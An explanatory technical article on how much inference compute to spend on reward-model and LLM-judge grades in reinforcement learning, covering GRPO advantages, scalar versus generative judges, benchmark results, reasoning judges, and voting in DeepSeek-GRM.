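# Spending more inference compute on reward model judgments, and what it costs in reinforcement learning

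## What a judgment is and what it costs to make one

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by repeating three steps. The model answers prompts, a grader scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model under training is the policy, each answer it samples is a rollout, and the score is the reward. For some tasks, the grader can be a short program that compares a final number with a known solution or runs code against unit tests. Much of what people ask of language models, such as advice, summaries or an explanation of a contract, can't be checked this way, so developers commonly use a second language model as the grader.

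That second model can return a numerical grade as soon as it has read the answer, or it can write an assessment first. Writing an assessment often makes the grade more accurate, but it also takes more time and hardware. A training run may need millions of grades, so developers have to decide how much computation to use for each one.

### How a grade changes the policy

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop as a repeating cycle of Generation, Assessment and Training. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the grader turns each answer into a reward, and the optimiser uses the rewards to update the policy's parameters. The grader can be a program, a reward model or a prompted language model, so a developer can switch to one that uses more compute without changing the rest of the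 loop. The reward is usually a single number for the whole answer, given after the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formalises this by assigning every earlier token a reward of zero.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method for turning these numbers into updates. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy samples several rollouts for the same prompt, and each rollout receives an advantage:

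advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in the rollout gets that same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a grader gives four rollouts the scores 9, 3, 3 and 1. The mean is 4, and the standard deviation is 3 if we divide by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The advantages are then +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00. If the grader misses an error in one of the middling answers and scores it 9 as well, all four advantages change, to +0.98, +0.98, −0.70 and −1.26. Training then reinforces the flawed answer as strongly as the good one, and reinforces the good one about two fifths less than before.

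A grading error of one point can affect the policy as much as a larger one. With scores of 8, 7, 7 and 7, the top answer gets an advantage of +1.73, which is more than the answer scored 9 got in the example above, where it led by six points. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences whenever the scores in a group are close together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out this bias for questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If all four scores are equal, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no signal.

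The number of grades is large because the comparison needs a group of outputs for each question. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question and used about 144,000 questions, so one pass would require about 9.2 million grades.

### Scalar, generative and semi-scalar graders

A scalar reward model is a language model whose word-producing output layer has given way to a small layer, the scalar head, that outputs one number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person or a stronger model has marked one as better. The standard objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*:

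probability that the chosen answer wins = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is the model's score and σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number z to between 0 and 1. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the model assigns it a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A tie gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the rejected answer leads by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Such a shift also has no effect in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean from each score.

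A generative judge keeps the word-producing layer and grades by writing text. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version for mathematics. In its simplest form, the model receives a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the probability it assigns to "Yes" is the score. In a fuller form, the model writes a step-by-step check before the Yes or No. In one of the paper's examples, a man replaces cable television with streaming services. Two of the services cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle, and the proposed solution gives their total as $8 instead of $16. A verifier that outputs only a number scored this solution 0.999. The judge that wrote out its check scored it 0.0015, averaged over several attempts.

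The team picked that example to make a point, but their aggregate results agree with it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using the judge to pick the best of several candidate solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. This result covers only selecting answers from a fixed model, so it doesn't show how well a policy would perform if it were trained on the same scores.

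Many generative judges are general-purpose models with a grading prompt and no special training, so their accuracy depends a good deal on the prompt. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 on picking the correct answer from pairs in which one was correct and the other incorrect. Its mean accuracy was 0.68 with one judging prompt and 0.59 with another.

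A semi-scalar model falls between the scalar and generative types. It writes a critique, and a scalar head then produces a number. Ankner, Paul and colleagues built one in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024). They first trained a model to imitate critiques by the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. They then had the trained model write its own critiques and fitted the scalar head to those, again with the Bradley-Terry loss. The second step matters because the model relies on its own critiques when it is used. On the RewardBench benchmark, the models were more accurate than ordinary scalar models by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion.

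Graders also differ in how many answers they judge at once. A pointwise grader scores one answer by itself, and a pairwise grader picks the better of two. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) gives "3 out of 5" as an example of a pointwise verdict and "Response 1 is better than Response 2" as a pairwise one. A scalar reward model learns from pairs but scores answers one at a time, which suits GRPO because GRPO needs one number per rollout. Using a pairwise judge requires the extra step of converting its choices into those numbers. Comparing every pair of rollouts takes 28 judgments for a group of 8 and 2,016 for a group of 64. Judging each pair in both orders, to cancel a preference for whichever answer comes first, doubles those counts.

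### Why only some graders gain from a second try

A scalar reward model performs a fixed calculation, so it gives the same prompt and answer the same score every time, and averaging repeated scores doesn't improve the judgment. A generative judge picks each token from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the judge always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it sometimes picks others. Two critiques of the same answer may then make different arguments and reach different verdicts, and combining them can cancel some of the individual mistakes.

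In practice, outputs can vary even at temperature zero. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports in its evaluation notes that vLLM, a popular inference engine, gave different outputs for the same input when the batch size changed. This variation is a side effect of how the hardware groups its arithmetic, so there is no reason to expect it to provide a new assessment of the answer.

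Developers can therefore spend more compute on a written judgment by letting the judge reason longer before its verdict, sampling several judgments and combining them, or having a second model check the critiques and discard the poor ones. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that combines sampling with a checking model.

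### Reading is cheap, writing is slow

A language model can process all its input tokens in parallel, because they are available from the start. This phase is called prefill. The model then generates output tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it, in a phase called decoding. A scalar reward model only needs prefill, while a generative judge needs both phases.

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) explains that a model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. This estimate leaves out the attention mechanism, through which tokens draw on one another, because it usually adds little arithmetic in large models. The estimate applies both to tokens the model reads and to tokens it writes.

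The table applies the rule to a judge with 8 billion parameters and a prompt and answer that total 2,000 tokens. It assumes that the judge can process an answer once and reuse that computation for several critiques.

| Way of grading | Tokens written | Operations | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 0 | 32 trillion | 1 |
| One critique of 500 tokens | 500 | 40 trillion | about 500 |
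| One chain of reasoning of 4,000 tokens | 4,000 | 96 trillion | about 4,000 |
| Eight critiques of 500 tokens, in parallel | 4,000 | 96 trillion | about 500 |

According to Wu and colleagues, generating hundreds of reasoning tokens is orders of magnitude more demanding than running a scalar model. That overstates the difference in operations here, since a 500-token critique adds only a quarter, but it is right about the number of sequential steps, which largely determines the waiting time. In the last two rows, long reasoning and repeated sampling require the same amount of arithmetic, but the repeated critiques can run in parallel and finish in about an eighth of the steps.

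Decoding is also slow because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory at every step, about 16 gigabytes for this judge at two bytes per parameter, to produce just one token per answer. According to *Block Transformer* (2024), chips calculate two to three orders of magnitude faster than they fetch data, so computing speed typically limits prefill while memory traffic limits decoding. Pope and colleagues measured 29 milliseconds per generated token on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, using 64 chips and small batches. A 64-token reply took 1.9 seconds in total, nearly all of it spent on decoding.

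Grading many rollouts together helps because one fetch of the parameters serves the whole batch. It doesn't remove the problem, because the model also keeps a KV cache of intermediate results for each sequence, and sequences with different text cannot share a cache. For a model of over 500 billion parameters with standard attention, Pope and colleagues calculated that 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens would need 3 terabytes of cache, three times the size of the model. How much this adds to a full training step depends on the rest of the training loop.

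### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers mostly judge graders by static accuracy, which is how often their verdicts match reference labels on a fixed set of answers. *RewardBench* (2024) is the oldest of the common tests. Each of its 2,985 items pairs a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer, so random guessing scores 50%. The items cover chat, safety and reasoning. Most items in its harder successor, RewardBench 2, have one chosen answer and three rejected ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026), so random guessing scores 25% on those items.

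*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a grader detects subtle errors without being swayed by style. The same model wrote the good and the bad answer to each prompt, and each answer comes in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing each good version with each bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains that in the hard comparisons, the correct answer is the plainer of the two.

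The choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, scored 95.1 on RewardBench, while a reasoning judge with 32 billion parameters from *RM-R1* (2025) scored 90.9. On RM-Bench, INF-ORM scored 73.8 and the reasoning judge scored 83.9.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) consists of difficult answer pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with labels that reflect objective correctness. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that there are 350 pairs and that each judge sees them in both orders. In 2024 GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance. In 2026 Wu and colleagues' judge, with 8 billion parameters, scored 73.0, while Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model of the same size, scored 73.4. The scalar model was trained on 20 million annotated examples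 and the judge on 20,000. A model can therefore score well on hard pairs without written reasoning, though written reasoning may make it possible to do so with fewer labels.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark built by Frick and colleagues, contains 16,038 response pairs with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models. It also contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 sampled answers that a program marked right or wrong. These groups of 32 are closer than hand-picked pairs to what a grader scores in training. The team also trained policies with several reward models and checked which benchmark scores predicted the results. Among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

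A reference label can also reflect a preference that has no correct answer. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of answers both overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as specificity and clarity. With two models excluded for strong position bias, judges that chose different overall winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Much of their disagreement seems to come from how they weigh the attributes, which a longer critique may do little to change. Extra reasoning has more scope to help on questions with checkable answers, and agreement on some of these was much lower, at 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy.

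## Longer reasoning before the verdict

The most direct way to spend more compute on a judgment is to let the judge write more before it gives a verdict. A model that already reasons through mathematics problems can do the same with a grading prompt, without further training. A developer can also train the judge on labelled pairs of answers until it reasons well about which is better. Both approaches improve judgments of mathematics and code but help much less with most other material.

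### Training a judge to reason

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduces a way to train a judge without written-out examples of good grading, which few datasets contain. The method needs only pairs of answers with a label for the better one, which many datasets have. The judge, RRM, reads a question and two answers, writes out its reasoning, and then names the better answer, with no option to call a tie. It earns +1 if its choice matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, regardless of the reasoning it wrote.

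RRM was trained with GRPO, so at this stage the judge is the policy. It samples 16 judgments of each pair, each up to 8,192 tokens long, and receives a reward of +1 for each correct judgment and −1 for each wrong one. If 12 of the 16 pick the labelled answer, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, which gives each correct judgment an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then reinforces the reasoning in the 12 correct judgments along with their verdicts. The judge learns only from pairs on which its verdicts differ, because the advantages are all zero when all 16 agree.

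When a judge chooses between two options, guessing is right half the time, so some bad arguments receive a reward of +1 and the training signal is noisy. The method can still work because sound arguments should reach the labelled answer more often and receive more reward over many samples. But it doesn't guarantee that the critiques behind correct verdicts are correct.

The training set has about 420,000 pairs. About 180,000 of them come from questions with known solutions. Small models answered each question several times, and a program paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The rest cover more general requests, and their labels come from existing preference data or GPT-4o. The team started from Qwen models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning.

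Training changed how these models judged. In a keyword count, self-checking phrases such as "wait" or "make sure" appeared in 63% of the 32-billion-parameter judge's outputs, up from 53% for the starting model. The share with phrases such as "break down", which suggest solving the problem directly, fell from 17% to 8%. These counts describe the style of the reasoning, so we need accuracy results to tell whether the change was an improvement.

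Two other judges from May 2025, RM-R1 and J1, also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. At 32 billion parameters, RRM and RM-R1 scored about the same on RewardBench (91.2 and 90.9). On PPE's pairs with checkable answers, J1 scored 78.2 with 70 billion parameters and 32 judgments per pair, while the 32-billion-parameter RRM scored 80.7 with a single judgment. J1 started from a Llama model and RRM from one that already reasoned at length, so the gap may be due more to the starting models than to the training.

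### How much the reasoning itself contributes

Unlike an ordinary model, a trained reasoning judge has seen many labelled pairs and reasons before answering. To separate the effects of these two differences, the RRM team trained a control called DirectJudge from the same starting models and on the same pairs, but it gives its verdict without reasoning first. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

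| Category | 7B direct | 7B reasoning | 32B direct | 32B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Chat Hard | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Nearly all the benefit is in the reasoning category (mathematics and code), where the small judge gains 10.5 points and the large one 7.4. The small judge didn't train on the program-labelled pairs, so its gain can't come from practice on those. The effect on other categories is mixed. Reasoning before the verdict lowered the large judge's score by 4 points on the harder chat items and the small judge's by nearly 5 on safety. The overall gain at 32 billion parameters is only 0.8 points.

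Reasoning and model size can partly substitute for each other. In the reasoning category, the small judge with reasoning (90.0) nearly matches the large judge without it (90.9). Over the whole benchmark, the large judge without reasoning scores 8.2 points higher than the small judge with it, so a developer whose prompts are mostly chat would gain more from a larger model than from longer critiques.

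Reasoning also helps on questions without one right answer. On PandaLM Test, where human judgments also cover subjective qualities such as clarity and formality, it raised agreement by 2.6 points for the small judge and 2.1 for the large one.

RRM picked a correct answer from a group much more often than a scalar model did. The test used PPE's sets of 32 answers per question. RRM compared random pairs in a knockout tournament, where the winners advance and finding one winner takes 31 comparisons over five rounds. Averaged over mathematics problems and two sets of academic multiple-choice questions, the large RRM picked a correct answer 77.4% of the time, compared with 55.8% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, a scalar model with 27 billion parameters. Yet the scalar model scores higher on RewardBench, 94.3 to 91.2.

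This comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning. The scalar model is based on Gemma 2, while RRM's starting model specialises in solving problems and could probably answer many of these questions itself. The test didn't include DirectJudge, which would have separated the effect of reasoning from that of the starting model.

A tournament yields only a winner, but GRPO needs a score for every rollout, so the team converted wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. Rating 8 answers this way takes all 28 pairwise comparisons, while a tournament takes 7. When the large judge used each method to select the best of 8 answers to mathematics problems, Elo reached 90.3% and the tournament 90.0%, so four times as many long judgments did little to improve the choice of winner.

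The team also varied how many tokens RRM could use for reasoning. If the judge reached the limit before finishing, the team cut its reasoning off and gave it up to 100 tokens to state a verdict, which kept it from continuing to reason in its final answer. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the limit for judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This shows that interrupting a judge mid-reasoning hurts its accuracy. A judge trained under a tight limit might lose less accuracy, because it would have learned to reach the decisive point sooner.

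### The same model with thinking on and off

Judge training isn't necessary for reasoning to help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen3, a family of models with a thinking mode that the user can turn on or off. They ran three sizes in both modes on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. These models had learned to reason by solving problems and had no special training as judges. With thinking off, the judge still wrote a short explanation, so the comparison is between a little reasoning and a lot. Across the team's evaluation data, the results were:

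| Model size | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Token cost with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 19.1 times |
| 4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | 6.3 times |
| 8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 6.4 times |

Mathematics and coding showed the largest gains, both overall and per extra token, on all three benchmarks. Judgments on safety and knowledge questions improved little and sometimes got worse. RRM shows much the same pattern with different training and a different control, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one model family.

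The increase in tokens also depends on the dataset. With the 4B model, thinking multiplied the tokens by 11.2 on Magpie Ultra, a set of varied instructions, and by 3.4 on WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. The model therefore shortens its reasoning somewhat when there is less to work out.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two Llama-based judges with 8 billion parameters. The ordinary model was 67.3% accurate. A version that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 was 79.9% accurate and used about four times as many tokens. The two models differ in their training as well as in the length of their reasoning, so this gain is harder to attribute to reasoning than the Qwen3 result.

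In these figures, the 4B judge with thinking off is 3.6 points more accurate than the 1.7B judge with thinking on. As a rough estimate, assuming a 2,000-token prompt, a 150-token explanation, and two operations per parameter per token, the 4B judge needs about 17 trillion operations and 150 sequential steps. The 1.7B judge writes about 2,900 tokens, so it needs about as many operations but 19 times as many steps. The larger model is therefore a better choice here than longer reasoning.

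At the next size up, the 4B judge with thinking on beats the 8B judge with thinking off by 4.3 points and needs about a third less arithmetic, though it takes six times as many steps. Without reasoning, going from 4B to 8B added only 0.2 points. A developer who already has a capable small judge may therefore gain more from turning on reasoning than from switching to a larger judge, provided the extra time doesn't delay training too much.

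### When a check changes the verdict

Zhang and colleagues identify three patterns in their judges' outputs: reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something, adds nothing when the better answer is obvious, and hurts when it brings in irrelevant considerations. They illustrate each with one item.

The first problem, from JudgeBench, requires counting how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and each contributes one factor. One of them, 49, is 7 × 7 and contributes a second, so the count is 7 + 1 = 8. Answer B missed the extra factor from 49. With thinking off, the judge chose B anyway because its explanation was more detailed. With thinking on, the judge calculated the 8 itself, so it could check the answers against that result instead of relying on how convincing they sounded. It found that B had undercounted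 and chose A.

In the second item, from RM-Bench, two short answers explain why Mars looks red. One attributes the color to iron oxide and the other, incorrectly, to copper oxide. Both modes identified the error and chose the right answer, so the longer reasoning used more tokens to reach the same verdict.

The third is a multiple-choice knowledge question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The label favours answer B, which settled on option D. With thinking off, the judge chose B, partly because it committed to a single option as the question asked. With thinking on, the judge reasoned at length about the merits of a 128 Hz tuning fork, concluded that option I was correct, and chose A. Zhang and colleagues treat this as reasoning that spread beyond the question, but it also looks like a gap in the model's knowledge. Longer thinking can expose an arithmetic error through calculation,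 but it provides no similar check on a mistaken fact about tuning forks. This may be part of why knowledge questions gain so little.

Since the two modes make different mistakes, choosing between them for each item could work better than using one mode for every item. The team built a router called RACER to make that choice.

### DeepSeek's early result against long reasoning

In an early experiment from their 2025 paper on DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a long-reasoning model, as a judge on a sample of 300 benchmark items. It did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned for judging. They concluded that the long chains of thought used for reasoning tasks don't improve a general-purpose judge by much. With 300 items and accuracy near 85%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points, so a small gap between the two models could be chance.

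R1's scores by category suggest a different explanation. *Reward Reasoning Model* lists R1 at 84.9 on RewardBench overall, with 95.6 on reasoning but only 73.3 on safety and 73.7 on hard chat. R1 was already excellent at judging the kind of problem it had learned to solve, but it lost points where the labels depend more on a standard, such as when an assistant should refuse a request. A judge can learn that standard from labelled examples but can't work it out by thinking longer.

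Judge-specific training closed the gap. The 32-billion-parameter RRM, which learned its reasoning from R1's outputs, scored 90.7 on safety and 91.2 overall. DirectJudge, trained on the same pairs but without reasoning, scored 89.5 and 90.4. Overall, RRM beat R1 by 6.3 points and DirectJudge beat it by 5.5. The comparison is rough because R1 is a much larger model and neither judge started from its weights, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from the labels.

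In the Qwen3 comparison, the same models judged better with thinking on, without any judge training, so reasoning learned from solving problems does carry over to judging. The DeepSeek team's conclusion therefore looks right for safety and much of chat, where the gains are small or negative, but too broad for mathematics and code.

### When the judge has a reference answer

In all these tests, the judge had to decide for itself what a good answer would be. When a training set includes reference answers, the judge only has to decide whether a rollout agrees with them. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) studied this case in *SLMJURY* with 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, then marked the solution correct or incorrect. In one setting, the judge had 10 tokens and instructions to look only at the final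 answer. In the other, it could reason for up to 8,192 tokens. Three of the models always reason first and can't answer in 10 tokens, so the comparison covers the other 13.

On average across eight datasets, reasoning helped seven judges and hurt six. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, gained 22.4 points, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 3.1. All four judges with at least 8 billion parameters did better with the short verdict. The best result, 89.6%, came from Microsoft's Phi-4 answering in 10 tokens.

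On mathematics, eight of the 13 judges scored higher with short verdicts, by 2 to 7 points on individual datasets. In the Qwen3 results, by contrast, reasoning helped most on mathematics. The difference is probably that these judges were given the reference answer. In the 7-and-50! example, reasoning helped because it produced the number 8. A judge that already has the 8 in its prompt only needs to compare it with the solution's final answer of 7, and further reasoning mainly creates a chance to reverse a correct verdict.

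On general tasks, eight of the 13 judges scored higher when they reasoned before the verdict. Qwen3-4B's score on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, rose from 71.4% to 94.6% with reasoning. Some of these differences may come from the prompts, since only the short prompt included an instruction to ignore everything except the final answer.

The same models also scored open-ended writing, which has no answer key. Phi-4-Reasoning shares a base model with Phi-4 but always reasons at length. Laddha and colleagues compared each model's scores for 80 conversations with those of two much larger models. The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation) was 0.57 for the reasoning version and 0.215 for plain Phi-4. On 1,600 summaries with human ratings, plain Phi-4 agreed more with the ratings, at 0.52 compared with 0.48 for the reasoning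 version. Since the reasoning version agreed more with other language models but not with people, it is unclear whether its scores were better.

Longer reasoning can also make a judge more sensitive to its instructions. In one experiment, five judges each graded under six personas set in the system prompt, such as a strict or lenient grader. Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by 1.1 points between personas with a budget of 10 tokens and by 11.7 points with 8,192. At the larger budget, the strict persona alone cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%. Three of the five judges became more sensitive with the larger budget, and two became less sensitive. A developer who turns reasoning on should therefore retest the grading prompt, even if it worked well for short verdicts.

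### Where extra tokens stop helping

Most of these experiments compare some reasoning with little or none. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) varies the amount of reasoning more finely. Its benchmark contains 630 pairs of answers to questions about long video collections. The evidence for each question lies at two points in roughly 100 hours of footage, and the worse answer contains more serious visual errors that the transcript doesn't reveal. The judge receives 128 frames and either the matching audio or its transcript.

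For Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, accuracy was 51.7% at the minimal reasoning setting, barely above chance. It rose to 59.2% at low effort, 59.5% at medium and 59.7% at high. The half-point gain from low to high amounts to about three of the 630 pairs, which is too small to distinguish from noise, while output nearly doubled from 1,035 tokens per judgment to 1,948.

The curve probably flattens because the judge often lacks the evidence it needs, which longer reasoning can't supply. Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that their four strongest judges got wrong. In about 61% of cases, the search step never retrieved the deciding part of the video. In another 15%, it found the right 30 seconds but sampled frames that missed the deciding moment. Only about 16% were reasoning errors.

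This flat curve may not hold for stronger judges, because Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite is a weak judge for this task. It reversed its verdict on roughly half the pairs when the two answers swapped places, and the best model on the benchmark reached 75.4%. The cost increase was also unusually small. Going from low to high effort raised the price of the whole run by only 8%, from $8.79 to $9.50, because each prompt contained about 84,000 tokens. When a judge reads short text answers, output makes up far more of the cost, and the same increase in effort would be harder to justify.

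A judge can fail even with all the evidence in the prompt, because it hasn't identified what to look for. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on medical notes that software drafts from recorded consultations. Their benchmark contains 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy with one error. The copy leaves out a fact in 298 pairs and adds or alters something in the other 202. The judge reads the transcript, scores each note, and succeeds if it scores the flawed note lower, which guessing would achieve half the time.

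Across eight judge designs, the success rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered content and 50% to 63% for omissions. Fox and colleagues tried new wording, voting and automatic prompt optimisation. These changed how readily the judges flagged notes, but none made the judges reliable at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

The judges improved when the team had them follow a fixed reasoning structure. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note leaves it out. A judge asked only "is anything missing?" has no passage to examine. If it first lists every fact in the transcript, it can then check whether the note records the allergy, which has a definite answer. The team built a pipeline that does this in separate steps, and it flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that ran the same procedure in one call flagged 36.9%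 and 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note.

About a third of the improvement came from having the list and the rest from checking each fact separately. For a judge that grades rollouts, this suggests specifying what to list and check before increasing its token budget. The better method still missed nearly two thirds of the flawed notes, and both methods failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

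## Sampling several critiques and voting

A judge can grade the same answer several times and combine the verdicts instead of reasoning for longer. Liu and colleagues designed DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters, to work this way. Voting improves it by about one point over its best single judgment. The gain is small because voting can't correct a mistake that the judge makes in nearly every sample. Different models on a panel also often share such mistakes.

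### How DeepSeek-GRM grades an answer

Given a prompt and one or more answers, DeepSeek-GRM first lists principles, the criteria that a good answer to that prompt should meet. It then critiques each answer against them and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. One of the team's example prompts is a request for a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies or metaphors. Suitable principles would include coverage of the core material and the quality of the analogies.

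The quality of the principles matters a good deal. On RewardBench's harder chat items, Gemma-2-27B, the model underlying DeepSeek-GRM, scored 59.1 without principles and 64.0 with principles it wrote itself. It scored 68.0 with principles written by GPT-4o and filtered to keep only those that had led to correct scores. The filter used the test items' labels, so 68.0 indicates how much good principles could help a judge that learned to write them.

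DeepSeek-GRM can also score a list of answers in one call. On test items with several answers each, its accuracy was within half a point of what it got by scoring them in pairs. Eight votes on a GRPO group of eight rollouts would therefore take 8 calls instead of 64, although each call would have to critique all eight.

### Training the judge to write principles

The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages. In the first, rejective fine-tuning, the judge learns to imitate good judgments by another model. DeepSeek-V2.5 judged each item three times, and the team discarded any judgment that didn't give the labelled best answer the highest score. They also discarded items that the model judged correctly all three times, because these were too easy.

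Some items were so hard that three attempts rarely produced a correct judgment. For these, the team also collected judgments written with the correct answer in the prompt. These hinted judgments sometimes gave the known result without any analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. The final mix contained 186,000 selected judgments and about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO and rewards of +1 and −1, as for RRM. The judge writes four judgments of each item, and a judgment counts as correct only if it scores the labelled best answer higher than all the others. A tie for first place counts as a failure, which pushes the judge to separate answers it might otherwise score the same. Some items have only one answer, labelled 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect, and the judge has to output that label.

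The team used a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the judge's performance collapsed on some types of item when the penalty was weak. Both stages together took about 35 hours on 128 A100 GPUs.

Having the judge write principles improved its score more than voting did. Averaged over the team's benchmarks, the full judge scored 69.9 with a single judgment, while a version that didn't write principles scored 67.5 with one judgment and 68.0 with eight votes.

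### What the votes add

To vote, DeepSeek-GRM samples k judgments at a temperature of 0.5 and adds up the scores for each answer:

total for answer i = score in judgment 1 + score in judgment 2 + … + score in judgment k

Adding the scores also makes the scale finer. A single judgment allows only ten values, so good answers often tie, and GRPO can't distinguish between tied rollouts. Eight judgments allow 73 totals, from 8 to 80. Suppose two answers both get 7 in the first judgment. Over all eight, one might get 7, 8, 7, 7, 8, 6, 7 and 8, for a total of 58, while the other gets 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 6, 7 and 7, for a total of 54.

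ReaLMistake is a benchmark on which the judge scores single answers that may contain errors. Eight votes raised the chance that a sound answer scores higher than a flawed one, counting ties as half, from 72.2% to 74.4%. The finer scale may explain part of this gain.

The team's main average covers RewardBench, the two halves of PPE (human votes and checkable answers), and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. On this average, DeepSeek-GRM scored 67.9 with one sample, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. With greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), a single call scored 69.9, which is 0.7 points below eight votes and 1.1 below 32. The 3.1-point gain from one random sample to 32 therefore overstates the benefit of voting.

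The table makes the same comparison for other judges built on Gemma-2-27B.

| Judge | One sample | One greedy call | Eight votes | Gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, first training stage only | 67.8 | 68.8 | 69.3 | +0.5 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 68.5 | 68.7 | 68.8 | +0.1 |
| Pairwise judge with the same two training stages | 67.0 | 67.8 | 67.6 | −0.2 |

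Critique-out-Loud gained almost nothing because its scalar head returned nearly the same number for each critique, even when the critiques differed a lot. The pairwise judge only names a winner, so its votes don't record how large the difference was. Eight votes did slightly worse than one greedy call. Liu and colleagues conclude that their training makes voting more effective, but reinforcement learning raises voting's gain over greedy decoding only from 0.5 to 0.7 points.

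Most of the improvement from 32 votes came on RewardBench, where the score rose from 86.0 to 88.5, while each of the other three benchmarks rose by less than a point. On PPE's checkable answers, the judge's score rose from 59.8 to 60.4, but a scalar model with the same base and compatible training data scored 66.7. On the coding pairs in that set, the judge scored 50.1 with one greedy call and 49.9 with 32 votes. Both scores are about chance, so the judgments contained no useful signal for voting to combine. With the correct answer in the prompt, a single call scored 91.6 on the whole set. The judge's main problem on this set was therefore failing to work out the correct answer, which more samples didn't fix.

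Liu and colleagues also compare voting with using a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5 with 32 votes, and a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4 with one greedy call. The larger model was at a disadvantage because it went through only the first training stage, with 50,000 selected judgments and no reinforcement learning.

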